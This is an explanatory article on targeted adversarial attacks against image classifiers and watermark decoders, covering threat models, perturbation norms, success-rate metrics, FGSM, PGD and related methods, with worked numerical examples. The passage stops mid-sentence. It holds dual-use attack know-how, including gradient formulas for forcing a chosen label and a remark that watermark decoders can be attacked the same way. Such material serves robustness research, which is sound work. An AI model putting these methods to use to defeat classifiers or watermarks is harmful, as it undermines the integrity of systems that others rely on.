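# Targeted adversarial attacks on classifiers and watermark decoders

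## Classifiers, perturbations and what the attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine learning model gives a wrong output. The attack is untargeted if any wrong output will do, and targeted if the attacker picks one output in advance and alters the input until the model gives it. Most of the research deals with image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, but the method also works on other networks, including the decoders that read hidden watermarks from images and recordings.

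Athalye's *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples* starts with a photograph of a cat, which is labelled correctly by Inception v3, a network trained on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet picture collection. Athalye arbitrarily picks "guacamole" as the target and adjusts the pixels in a hundred steps, so that no colour value ends up more than 2/255 of the full range from its original value. The result looks like the same photograph, but the network classifies it as guacamole with a probability of about 99%. In this basic form, the attack fails when Athalye rotates the altered picture by 22.5 degrees.

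### From pixels to a decision

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. Each pixel of a colour image has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image h pixels high and w pixels wide has 3hw numbers. A 256×256 image has 196,608. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, called its grey level. Researchers mostly divide these values by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) do in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*.

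The network passes this list through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function, and the end of the series gives one raw score for every class. These raw scores are the logits, written z₁ to zₖ for k classes, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ))

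The classifier picks the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the second logit by 2 gives its class a probability of 0.71, so the classifier picks that class instead. An attacker only needs to shift the logits relative to one another until the wrong class has the highest logit.

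Training uses pictures with known labels. For each picture, the cross-entropy loss measures how badly the network did. It is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the right label, so it is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls. Athalye's program prints the same loss for the label "guacamole", which is 4.19 after ten steps, 0.58 after twenty and 0.0089 after a hundred, corresponding to probabilities of about 1.5%, 56% and 99%. The backpropagation algorithm then computes the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, applying the chain rule layer by layer from the loss back towards the input. Together, these rates are the gradient with respect to the weights, and training moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

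The same calculation works for pixels. The loss depends on them too, since the first layer multiplies pixels by weights, so carrying the chain rule through to the input gives a rate of change for every pixel value. For the 256×256 image, this input gradient is a list of 196,608 numbers. The attacker uses the sign of each number to decide whether to brighten or darken that value, and its size to judge how much difference that would make. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), a set of MIT lecture notes, describes the attack as training with the roles swapped, where the attacker holds the parameters fixed and optimises the input. *Adversarial Examples*, a notebook on the University of Toronto's computer science site, does this with handwritten digits. It adds faint random noise to a 5, then runs a thousand iterations of an otherwise ordinary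 training loop towards the label 3, adjusting the noise instead of the weights. The final image still looks like a 5 to a person.

It is easier to see why such small changes are enough in a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. Mądry and colleagues show that if every value may move by up to ε, the attacker does best to move each one by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which raises the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With 196,608 weights of size 0.01 and an ε of 2/255, the score rises by about 15, which would overturn almost any softmax decision. Random noise of the same strength would typically move the score by only about 0.03, because its effects mostly cancel. Deep networks are not linear, but those built with the most common non-linear function, the ReLU, are linear in pieces, and one hypothesis attributes their weakness to the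 same accumulation of tiny effects.

Like a classifier, a watermark decoder is a network that maps pixels to a decision, in this case a string of bits, each with its own logit. Anyone who has the decoder's parameters can therefore compute its input gradient the same way.

### Measuring the change

The change that the attacker adds to the input x is the perturbation, written δ, so the altered input is x + δ. The perturbation budget ε is the largest δ allowed, and it means something only together with a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a list of numbers. Two norms do most of the work in this field:

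- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²).

An ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 lets each value change by at most two grey levels. A value of 120 can become anything from 118 to 122, and all 196,608 values can change by the full two levels at once.

The ℓ2 length of such a change grows with the number of pixels, so it is awkward for comparing images of different sizes. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average squared change, ‖δ‖₂²/n, where n is the number of values. Papers on watermarking and image compression tend to report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) instead. On the 0-to-1 scale, PSNR is 10·log₁₀(1/MSE)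 decibels, and a higher figure means a smaller change.

If all 196,608 values of the 256×256 image change by the full 2/255, the perturbation has an ℓ∞ norm of 2/255, or about 0.0078, and an ℓ2 norm of √196,608 × 2/255, or about 3.48. The mean squared error is (2/255)², or about 0.00006, and the PSNR is 42.1 dB. This is the lowest PSNR the budget permits, and a perturbation that leaves some values unchanged will have a higher one. A budget of 16/255, common in some lines of research, allows the PSNR to fall to 24 dB.

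These measures can be poor guides to how visible a change is. An attacker could also change just twelve of the 196,608 values from 0 to 1. The PSNR would again be 42.1 dB, but the picture would have up to a dozen bright specks, and the ℓ∞ norm would be at its maximum of 1. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that no such metric matches human perception perfectly. This matters little when the changes are small enough. In one extreme case, they made Inception v3 misclassify ImageNet pictures by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a shift of one grey level. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would fool a range of classifiers, without a chosen target. The mean squared error needed to succeed on 90% of images was typically between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶, a PSNR of 40 to 60 dB.

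Research on attacks against learned models goes back to at least 2004, but the discovery that invisible changes can fool deep networks came in December 2013. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) ran targeted attacks, searching for the smallest change to an image that would make the network give it a label they chose. They altered a set of pictures so that AlexNet, known from the 2012 ImageNet contest, labelled them all "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065, under two grey levels. They also found that the same altered image often fooled other classifiers with different architectures or training data, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) summarises. This finding mattered more for security because an attacker might not need access to the network under attack.

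### What the attacker sees

In security research, a threat model states the conditions under which an attack succeeds or fails. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For the attacks described here, the goal is to produce either a chosen output or any wrong one, and the capability is the perturbation budget. The attacker's knowledge has three main levels.

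In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters, and can therefore compute logits, loss and exact input gradients as often as they like without anyone noticing. The cat and the handwritten 5 were both white-box attacks.

In the query setting, the attacker can only send inputs and see the classifier's answers. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes score-based attacks, where the attacker sees the scores behind the answer, from decision-based attacks, where the attacker sees only the winning label. An attacker who sees scores can tell at once that a small change has raised "guacamole" from 1% to 2%, whereas the label stays "cat" until the decision flips, so most small changes give no information to an attacker who sees only labels.

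In the transfer setting, the attacker has neither the target model's parameters nor its outputs. The attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate model they have, and relies on the effect that Szegedy and colleagues found to make it work on the target model too.

Carlini and colleagues think a defence should be tested against a white-box attacker, even though most companies keep their models private. A defence that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand one with less, but the reverse does not hold. They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A defender may still keep a small secret such as a key, provided it is easy to replace after a leak and nobody can extract it by sending queries. A network's weights meet the first condition poorly, since replacing them means training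 again. Whether they meet the second is also doubtful, because Carlini and Wagner point to earlier work in which attackers trained a substitute on a model's answers and then transferred attacks from the substitute to the original.

### Counting successes

The usual summary of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of inputs on which the attacker gets the wanted output within the budget. For a targeted attack on N inputs, where the attacker wants the label tᵢ for input xᵢ, it can take this form:

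ASR(ε) = (1/N) × the number of inputs for which C(xᵢ + δᵢ) = tᵢ and ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

Here C(x) is the classifier's decision. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the label the attacker chose. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) defines both. On the same altered images, the targeted success rate cannot exceed the untargeted rate, because every image classified as the target is also misclassified. A reported success rate is therefore incomplete without the type of attack.

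The choice of inputs also affects the measured success rate. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues count only images that the classifier got right before the attack. Without that filter, the classifier's ordinary mistakes count as successful attacks. Against a classifier with 80% accuracy, an attacker who accepts any wrong label starts with a 20% success rate before changing any pixels.

Above all, a success rate can't be interpreted without its perturbation budget. At ε = 1 on the ℓ∞ scale, the attacker may replace the cat with a real photograph of guacamole, and a success rate of 100% would show only that the classifier recognizes guacamole. At ε = 0, the attacker can't change the image at all. Every published rate falls between these extremes, and an author can change it substantially by picking a convenient ε. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, call the rate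 highly sensitive to this choice and warn that an attack may do well at one budget and poorly at another. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) addresses this by reporting the whole curve of success against budget. The same curve also gives the distortion needed to reach a fixed success rate, such as the 90% used for the 40-to-60 dB range above.

The success rate depends just as much on access. Wang and colleagues ran a standard untargeted gradient attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 on a surrogate, the widely used network ResNet-50, then tested the same altered images on other networks. The attack succeeded on 99.6% of images on the surrogate, 36.5% on VGG-16, an older network of a related design, and 7.5% on a vision transformer, whose architecture is quite different. The 99.6% figure is therefore a badly misleading measure of the danger to a private model. The 7.5% figure doesn't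 prove safety either, since stronger transfer methods in the same benchmark succeed far more often.

An attack's measured success can also depend on the software used to run it. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 attacks on nine networks and scored each by how close it came to the best result any of them achieved across all budgets. APGD, a well-regarded attack, scored 90.9% on small images when run from one code library and 26% from another. A low success rate may therefore reflect a badly implemented attack as easily as a robust model.

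## How a targeted attack differs from an untargeted one

An attacker who accepts any wrong label and an attacker who insists on "guacamole" can use the same gradients, the same norm and the same budget. They differ only in which answers count as success. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), both goals take the form of one optimisation problem. If the image x has the true label y, and C(x + δ) is the classifier's decision on the altered image, the attacker has to

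minimise ‖δ‖ subject to C(x + δ) ∈ T

where T is the set of acceptable answers. For an untargeted attack, T contains every label except y. For a targeted attack, it contains only the target t. On ImageNet, that leaves the untargeted attacker 999 acceptable answers and the targeted attacker one.

The smallest untargeted change is therefore the smallest of the targeted changes across all the wrong classes. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate alternative to running a targeted attack towards every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original input.

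The decision C jumps from one label to another, which gives a gradient method nothing to follow, so attackers usually work with a loss instead. With L(x, c) for the cross-entropy loss on label c, and a fixed budget ε, the two problems become:

- Untargeted: maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.
- Targeted: minimise L(x + δ, t) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The earlier classifier has logits of 2, 1 and 0. If the first class is correct, an untargeted attacker starts from a loss of 0.41 on that class and increases it, regardless of which class gains the lost probability. An attacker who wants the third class starts from a loss of 2.41 on that class and decreases it.

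The loss indicates success more reliably in a targeted attack than in an untargeted one. Once the loss on the target falls below log 2, or about 0.69, the target has more than half the probability, so the classifier must predict it. An untargeted attack can raise the loss on the true label well above 0.69 and still fail. With 1,000 classes, the classifier can still predict the true label at a probability just over 1/1,000, a loss of about 6.9, if the other 999 classes share the rest evenly.

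*Square Attack* (2019), which presents a query-based attack, states the success condition for each goal in terms of the logits z_k, where k is a class. An untargeted attack succeeds when at least one other class has a higher logit than the true class y, or z_y < max z_k over all k ≠ y. For a targeted attack, the target class t must have a higher logit than every other class, or z_t > max z_k over all k ≠ t.

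With only two classes, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same problem, because the only wrong label is the target. Both objectives also push the pixels in the same direction, since the two probabilities add up to 1 and raising the loss on the correct label lowers it on the other. Decoding a single bit of a watermark payload is a two-class decision, although a string of m bits has 2ᵐ possible values.

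### An example with three classes

Targeted and untargeted attacks can become different problems once there is a third class. For example, a linear classifier might take two numbers as input and have weights (1, 0) for class 1, (0, 1) for class 2 and (−1, −1) for class 3. The input (2, 1.5) has logits of 2, 1.5 and −3.5, so the classifier picks class 1.

Any two classes a and b have equal logits along a straight line. The distance from the input to that line is |z_a − z_b| / ‖w_a − w_b‖, the gap between their logits divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors.

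| Tie between | Logit gap | Length of weight difference | Distance | Nearest point on the line | Highest logit there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.35 | (1.75, 1.75) | Classes 1 and 2 |
| Classes 1 and 3 | 5.5 | 2.24 | 2.46 | (−0.2, 0.4) | Class 2 |
| Classes 2 and 3 | 5.0 | 2.24 | 2.24 | (1, −0.5) | Class 1 |

The untargeted attacker moves the input slightly more than 0.35 towards class 2, since a move of exactly 0.35 would only produce a tie. An attacker who targets class 2 makes the same move.

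Class 3 is much harder to reach. A move of 2.46 brings it level with class 1, but the logits are then −0.2, 0.4 and −0.2, so class 2 has the highest. A move of 2.24 brings it level with class 2, but class 1 is still ahead. For class 3 to have the highest logit, the input (x₁, x₂) must satisfy both 2x₁ + x₂ < 0 and x₁ + 2x₂ < 0. These inputs form a wedge whose closest point to (2, 1.5) is its tip at the origin, √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5 away. That is farther than either of class 3's boundaries alone, and about seven times as far as class 2.

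*Tailoring Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Targeted Class Manipulation* (Labib, Mondal and colleagues, 2023) explains how DeepFool, a well-known untargeted attack, applies the same distance formula to deep networks. DeepFool replaces the weights with the gradients of the logits at the current image, which treats the network as linear for one step. It computes the distance to the boundary with every other class, steps to the nearest boundary, and repeats until the label changes.

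In their targeted version, Labib and colleagues use only the boundary between the original class and the target. This saves a lot of computation when there are many classes, but it ignores other classes that could outscore the target. In the three-class example, their formula would move the input to (−0.2, 0.4), which is in class 2. It would stall there because classes 1 and 3 have equal scores, so the next step has length zero. Such an exact stall is unlikely in a real network because its boundaries are curved, but Labib and colleagues report that an earlier targeted version of DeepFool could get stuck before reaching its target.

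In one example, DeepFool changes a photograph of a goose by 0.23% and the classifier labels it "albatross", while the targeted version changes it by 1.57% to get "mongoose". This sevenfold difference exaggerates how much more the image must change to get a chosen label, because the two attacks stopped at different confidence levels. DeepFool stopped with albatross at 48.57% and goose at 48.51%, whereas the targeted attack continued until mongoose reached 95%.

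*Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) provides indirect evidence of intervening classes in real networks. Its method is meant to repair an adversarial image by attacking it again without a target, which works if the nearest boundary leads back to the original class. Repair is harder after a targeted attack, which usually ends farther from the original image. It can fail if the network ranked the target class low, because the regions of other classes lie between the adversarial image and the original class.

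### Easy and hard targets

Some targets are close and others are far away, so a targeted success rate depends on how the experimenter picks them. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three conventions:

- Average case: pick the target at random from the incorrect labels.
- Best case: attack towards every incorrect label and report the easiest.
- Worst case: attack towards every incorrect label and report the hardest.

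In the three-class example with a budget of 1, the best-case success rate is 100%, the average-case rate is 50% and the worst-case rate is 0%. A classifier's ordinary mistakes inflate the best-case rate, just as they inflate the success rate of an untargeted attack.

Carlini and Wagner's attacks always succeeded, whatever the target, but the choice of target affected how much the image had to change. On Inception v3, the mean ℓ2 distance was 0.32 for an untargeted attack, 0.96 for a random target and 2.22 for the least likely class. The spread was far wider when they minimised the number of altered pixels, at 48, 410 and 5,200 out of about 89,000. It was narrower in the ℓ∞ norm, at 0.004, 0.006 and 0.01, but 0.004 is a single grey level, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store.

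With a weaker attack, success can depend so heavily on the choice of target that any one success rate, quoted alone, would be misleading. Carlini and Wagner also tested the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the same amount in a single step, and searched for the smallest step that worked. On Inception v3, it succeeded on 100% of images without a target, 2% with a random target and none with the least likely class. On handwritten digits, it succeeded 100%, 42% and 0% of the time in the best, average and worst cases.

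### Whether larger images narrow the gap

These experiments seem to suggest that, as images grow, forcing a chosen label takes a larger change relative to an untargeted attack. The mean ℓ2 distance for a random target was 1.3 times that for the easiest target on 28×28 handwritten digits and 1.9 times on CIFAR-10's 32×32 colour photographs. On Inception v3's 299×299 inputs, it was 3.0 times the untargeted distance. But the subject matter also changes, and the number of classes rises from 10 to 1,000, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of image size.

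Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues isolated the effect of input size by shrinking pictures. They built three datasets. VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, and Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated images, and the classifier has to identify which of ten image generators made each one. Every picture comes in four sizes, 64×64, 128×128, 256×256 and 400×400, so the input grows from 12,288 values to 480,000 while the content stays the same.

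For each dataset and size, they trained four architectures: MobileNetV3, EfficientNetV2, ResNet-50, and a small classifier on top of CLIP, a pretrained image encoder. They prepared each architecture in four ways: ordinary training, adversarial training (which adds attacked images to the training set), cleaning the input with JPEG compression before classification, and cleaning it with a denoising network. This makes 64 networks per dataset and 192 in all.

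The attack took many small gradient steps, with a budget too large to limit it, and stopped as soon as it succeeded. This gave an estimate of the smallest sufficient change for each image. For the targeted attacks, the researchers used every class in turn as the target, leaving out images that belonged to that class or that the network already assigned to it. They compared the mean squared error the attacks needed to succeed on 90% of images.

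As picture size increased from 64×64 to 400×400, the mean squared error of untargeted attacks fell by a factor of about 6 on Food-30 and more than 20 on ResynthDB. Targeted attacks also became easier, and every combination of original class and target was attainable in practice. The table gives the ratio of targeted to untargeted mean squared error for the most robust network at each size.

| Dataset | Target | 64×64 | 128×128 | 256×256 | 400×400 |
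|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | Average | 3.82 | 3.32 | 2.17 | 2.25 |
| VegSeed | Hardest | 6.25 | 4.50 | 2.97 | 3.15 |
| Food-30 | Average | 3.56 | 3.17 | 2.92 | 2.63 |
| Food-30 | Hardest | 5.46 | 5.00 | 4.15 | 4.41 |
| ResynthDB | Average | 3.46 | 2.27 | 2.52 | 3.90 |
| ResynthDB | Hardest | 6.46 | 3.41 | 3.71 | 6.48 |

Mean squared error grows with the square of the change to the image, so these ratios make the differences look larger than they are. Their square roots give the ratios of amplitude. On VegSeed, the average target required a perturbation 1.95 times as strong as the untargeted one at the smallest size and 1.5 times as strong at the largest. For the hardest network to fool, the stronger perturbation lowered the PSNR at 400×400 from 43.6 dB to 40.1 dB.

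Food-30 provides the clearest evidence that the gap narrows, because the same kind of network, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, was the most robust at every size. On VegSeed, the most robust network was an EfficientNet at 64×64 and a ResNet-50 at the other sizes. On ResynthDB, it changed from a MobileNet to an EfficientNet and then to CLIP with JPEG compression. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute the irregular ResynthDB figures to numerical noise, since the perturbations there are extremely small. The changes of network could also be responsible, and the table isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

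The number of classes probably matters too. The amplitude ratio of 3.0 on Inception v3, which has 1,000 classes, is higher than any average-case figure in the 2026 study, whose datasets have at most 30 classes. This is true even though the Inception v3 images fall between the study's two largest sizes. With 1,000 classes, some wrong class is likely to be very close to any given image, so an untargeted attack needs little distortion, but a random target is no closer. The comparison is only suggestive because the two papers measured distortion differently.

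### A theorem and its premises

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, the relative added difficulty of targeting a chosen label disappears as the input dimension n grows. Their theorem covers inputs in the cube [0, 1]ⁿ. It assumes that the probability density of the original class i never exceeds some finite bound Uᵢ, and that the region the classifier assigns to each label fills at least a share V₀ of the cube, where V₀ does not shrink as n grows.

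Now take an image from class i and any other label j. With probability at least 1 − Uᵢ·exp(−πnγ), the classifier already assigns the image to j, or there is an altered image that it assigns to j within a mean squared error of roughly

γ · (1 + √(ln(1/V₀) / (πnγ)))²

An earlier theorem gives a very similar guarantee for untargeted attacks with an error of γ alone. The expression in brackets therefore reflects the added difficulty of choosing the label, and it approaches 1 as n increases.

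The proof uses concentration of measure, the tendency of any large set in a high-dimensional space to lie close to nearly every point. If a set fills at least half the cube's volume, the points farther than r from the set fill at most exp(−πr²) of it. A target region is usually much smaller than half the cube, so the first step is to enlarge it by adding every point within a distance r₀ slightly greater than √(ln(1/V₀)/π).

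The enlarged region must fill at least half the cube. If it didn't, the points outside it would fill more than half, and the original region would lie farther than r₀ from all of them. By concentration, the original region would then have a volume below V₀, which contradicts the assumption. Enlarging the region again by √(nγ) leaves at most exp(−πnγ) of the cube uncovered. Because the density is bounded, the uncovered part also has a small probability.

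Choosing a label adds only the first enlargement, r₀, to the distance, and r₀ is the same in every dimension. A fixed mean squared error γ corresponds to a distance of √(nγ), which grows with the dimension n, so r₀ becomes smaller relative to it. With 15 regions of equal volume, r₀ is about 0.93, and with 1,000 it is only 1.48. For 15 regions and a γ of 10⁻⁴, the targeted error can be up to 3.4 times the untargeted one at 64×64 and 1.3 times at 400×400, according to the formula.

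The assumption about volume is doubtful. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues defend it by arguing that m regions have an average volume of 1/m, and that an accurate classifier must give each class a non-negligible part of the cube. But the smallest region can be far smaller than the average, and accuracy on photographs doesn't determine how a network divides the rest of the cube, which is nearly all coloured static.

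The assumption about density is less plausible, on evidence from the same paper. The paper fitted a box around the images of each class, aligned with the main directions in which those images vary, and found that the box's volume shrank at least exponentially with n. For an average VegSeed class at 96×96, where n is 27,648, the volume was about exp(−2.91n), or roughly exp(−80,000). If all the probability lies in so small a box, the density bound Uᵢ must be at least exp(80,000). With a γ of 10⁻⁴, the factor exp(−πnγ) is about exp(−9), which is far too large to offset this. The theorem then shows only that the probability of success is greater than a huge negative number, which is true of any probability.

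Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues acknowledge that real images violate the theorem's premises. They leave open whether the trend comes from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, the structure of the data or the design of the networks. The measured ratios are still evidence about these datasets, but the theorem doesn't explain them.

### Which kind of attack is stronger

Targeted attacks can be ranked above or below untargeted ones, depending on the measure. An attacker who can produce any chosen label can also produce a wrong one, so a targeted attack is more powerful in what it achieves, but it fails more often within the same budget. Carlini and Wagner call untargeted attacks strictly less powerful, which is true in the first sense. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) calls targeted attacks much weaker, which is true in the second.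 This older claim can be true even though a chosen label requires only a moderate amount of extra distortion.

The remark by Kurakin and colleagues concerns a competition at the 2017 NIPS machine learning conference, held entirely in the transfer setting. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best untargeted entry scored 0.78 and the best targeted entry 0.40. Every targeted entry scored zero against at least one of the defences. Targeted entries did worse because it is hard to make a chosen label transfer between networks. The same report describes a white-box targeted attack that almost always reaches its target after enough steps.

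Lindqvist (2021), in *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples*, treated the two statements as contradictory and tried to settle which was right by testing a small CIFAR-10 classifier with 84.3% accuracy. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack reduced accuracy to 8.5% without a target but only to 84.0% with random targets. Lindqvist concluded that targeted attacks are much weaker.

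The 84.0% accuracy is hard to believe. Carlini and Wagner reached every random target on the same dataset, and each of those successes is also a misclassification, so the accuracy should have collapsed. When Lindqvist set the attack to seek more confident errors, accuracy rose to 85.7%, which points to a fault in the set-up. The run was probably long enough, since Lindqvist allowed 1,000 iterations, which Carlini and Wagner found usually brings their attack within 5% of its best result. Lindqvist's PGD figures are more plausible, with 10.9% accuracy without a target and 44.9% with random targets. They show the familiar gap between untargeted and targeted attacks at a fixed budget, but they aren't evidence that a chosen label can't be reached.

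### Why robustness tests use both

Targeted attacks are useful to a defender even when every wrong label is equally bad. Defenders then usually measure robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still gets right after the attack. This figure is too high if the attack misses errors it could have caused. An untargeted search may miss them because it moves towards a class it can't reach within the perturbation budget, or drifts from one wrong class towards another. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) treats such switches as wasted work.

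An untargeted attack can be strengthened by aiming at each wrong class in turn and keeping the most successful result. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) introduced this method as MultiTargeted. It divides the usual number of restarts among the target classes and still outperforms untargeted PGD, so its advantage doesn't depend on extra restarts. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), the strongest model kept 61.10% accuracy under untargeted PGD and 56.30% under MultiTargeted, though MultiTargeted used more computation there. A similar attack in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* cut the robust accuracy of one defended classifier from 55% to 37%.

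*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, two of which are targeted. The targeted attacks try nine classes each, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10. On all but two of the more than 50 published models tested, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. Targeting was only partly responsible, since better step sizes and the mixture of methods also contributed.

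Trying every class takes a lot of computation on ImageNet, where there are 999 wrong ones. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) starts with the wrong class that has the highest predicted probability and stops at the first success. This order can be poor because a class with a high logit doesn't always have a nearby decision boundary. Suppose one class's logit is 1 below the top logit and the attacker can close the gap at a rate of 0.5 per unit of distance, while another's is 3 below but the gap closes at a rate of 6. To a linear approximation, the first boundary is 2 units away and the second is only 0.5. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) therefore takes the wrong classes with the highest logits and ranks them by the logit gap divided by the length of the difference between the gradients, the same ratio that DeepFool uses.

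A test that keeps only the result for the easiest target label measures the attacker's best case. Tiny changes to an image might make a classifier confuse similar dog breeds, while every attempt to make it classify an image as a stop sign fails. Its robust accuracy would be very low despite its resistance to that targeted attack. To estimate the chances of an attacker who needs a particular label, the tester has to run attacks towards that label and report their success rate separately.

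## Using gradients to push an input toward a chosen class

An attacker with white-box access to a model's gradients can search numerically for an input that produces a chosen label. Most of the methods below fix a weakness in an earlier one.

The search that Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013 to make AlexNet see ostriches looks for the smallest δ that gives the target label t while keeping every value of x + δ between 0 and 1. Because the label itself offers no gradient, they replaced that condition with a loss:

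minimise c·‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, t) subject to 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

L is the cross-entropy loss on the target, and c sets how heavily large changes are penalised. A low c lets the search reach the target easily but alters the image a lot, while a high c keeps the change small but may stop it from reaching the target. Szegedy and colleagues solved the problem with box-constrained L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss from recent gradients and keeps each value between upper and lower limits. They repeated the search for different values of c. They describe looking for the smallest c that works, which seems to be a slip, because c multiplies the size term and so the smallest change comes from the largest c that still reaches the target.

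This procedure would find the smallest successful change if the loss were convex, but for a neural network it may find a larger one. Still, on handwritten digits, changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced a classifier's accuracy to zero, while random noise about 16 times as strong left 51% of digits correctly classified. The main drawback is that each value of c requires a new search with many gradient computations.

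### One step along the sign

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reduced the search to a single gradient computation, the fast gradient sign method:

- Untargeted: x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L(x, y))
- Targeted: x′ = x − ε·sign(∇L(x, t))

Here ∇L is the gradient with respect to the input, and the sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1 or −1. The targeted version replaces the true label y with the target t and the plus with a minus, because the attacker now wants to reduce the loss.

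The method uses only the sign of each gradient entry because, as in the linear model described earlier, the best perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget changes every input value by the full ε, even values that have little effect.

Suppose the target's logit is 10 below that of the current class in a 256×256 image, and the gradient of this gap averages 0.01 in absolute size over the 196,608 values. With a step of 2/255, the gap shifts by

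196,608 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 15.4

The target class's logit goes from 10 below the original class's to 5.4 above it. The target was about 1/22,000 as probable as the original class and is now more than 200 times as probable. Each pixel value changes by two grey levels and contributes less than 0.0001 to the 15.4 shift in the logit difference.

For a linear model, this calculation is exact. On a logistic regression model that distinguishes 3s from 7s, the sign method with a budget of 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the input moves. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that the untargeted method gave an ImageNet classifier an error rate of 63% to 69% for budgets between 2 and 32 grey levels, whereas in a linear model the largest budget would have shifted the logits 16 times as far as the smallest. The changing gradient affects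 a targeted step more, because a direction that favours the target at the original image may favour a third class farther out. This is consistent with the 2% success rate with random targets on Inception v3.

### Many small steps

The obvious repair is to take a small step, compute the gradient again and continue. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, start from x₀ = x and repeat

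xₙ₊₁ = Clip(xₙ − α·sign(∇L(xₙ, t)))

where α is the step size and Clip returns each value to within ε of the original and to the valid range of pixel values. The untargeted version again has a plus sign and the true label. They moved each value by one grey level per step, taking 10 steps for a budget of 8 levels and 20 for a budget of 16. As the target they chose the class that the network considered least likely, to get more interesting mistakes than one breed of sled dog for another.

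The extra gradients greatly raise the success rate. When Carlini and Wagner tested the iterated method on Inception v3, it succeeded for 99% of random targets and 98% of least likely classes, while the single step succeeded for 2% and 0%. Choosing a target can also help an attacker who only wants the classifier to make an error. At a budget of 16 levels, the network correctly classified 1% of a sample of 102 images under Kurakin and colleagues' targeted version and 28% of another such sample under their untargeted version.

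In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) treated the iterated method as a case of projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard way to optimise within a constraint. After each step, a projection moves the input to the nearest point inside the budget. For the ℓ∞ norm, this is the same clipping as before. If a value started at 120 and the budget is two levels, a step to 123 is clipped back to 122. For the ℓ2 norm, the attacker usually steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length. If the perturbation δ is then longer than ε, the projection multiplies it by ε/‖δ‖₂.

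PGD also starts from a random point inside the budget. The attacker can run it several times and keep the best result, in case one run gets stuck. To see how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran untargeted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The final perturbations were typically at nearly right angles to one another, but their losses were almost the same. The researchers conjectured that no attack based on gradients of the loss would do much better than PGD.

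That experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because every run raised the loss on the true label. Attacks that target each wrong class in turn also use only gradients, but they find errors that untargeted PGD misses. Restarts reduce the risk of an unlucky starting point, but they can't make up for a poorly chosen loss.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Sign steps and PGD stay within a budget but make no attempt to use less of it. Carlini and Wagner went back to the 2013 approach of weighing size against success, and changed nearly every part of it. Their ℓ2 attack is

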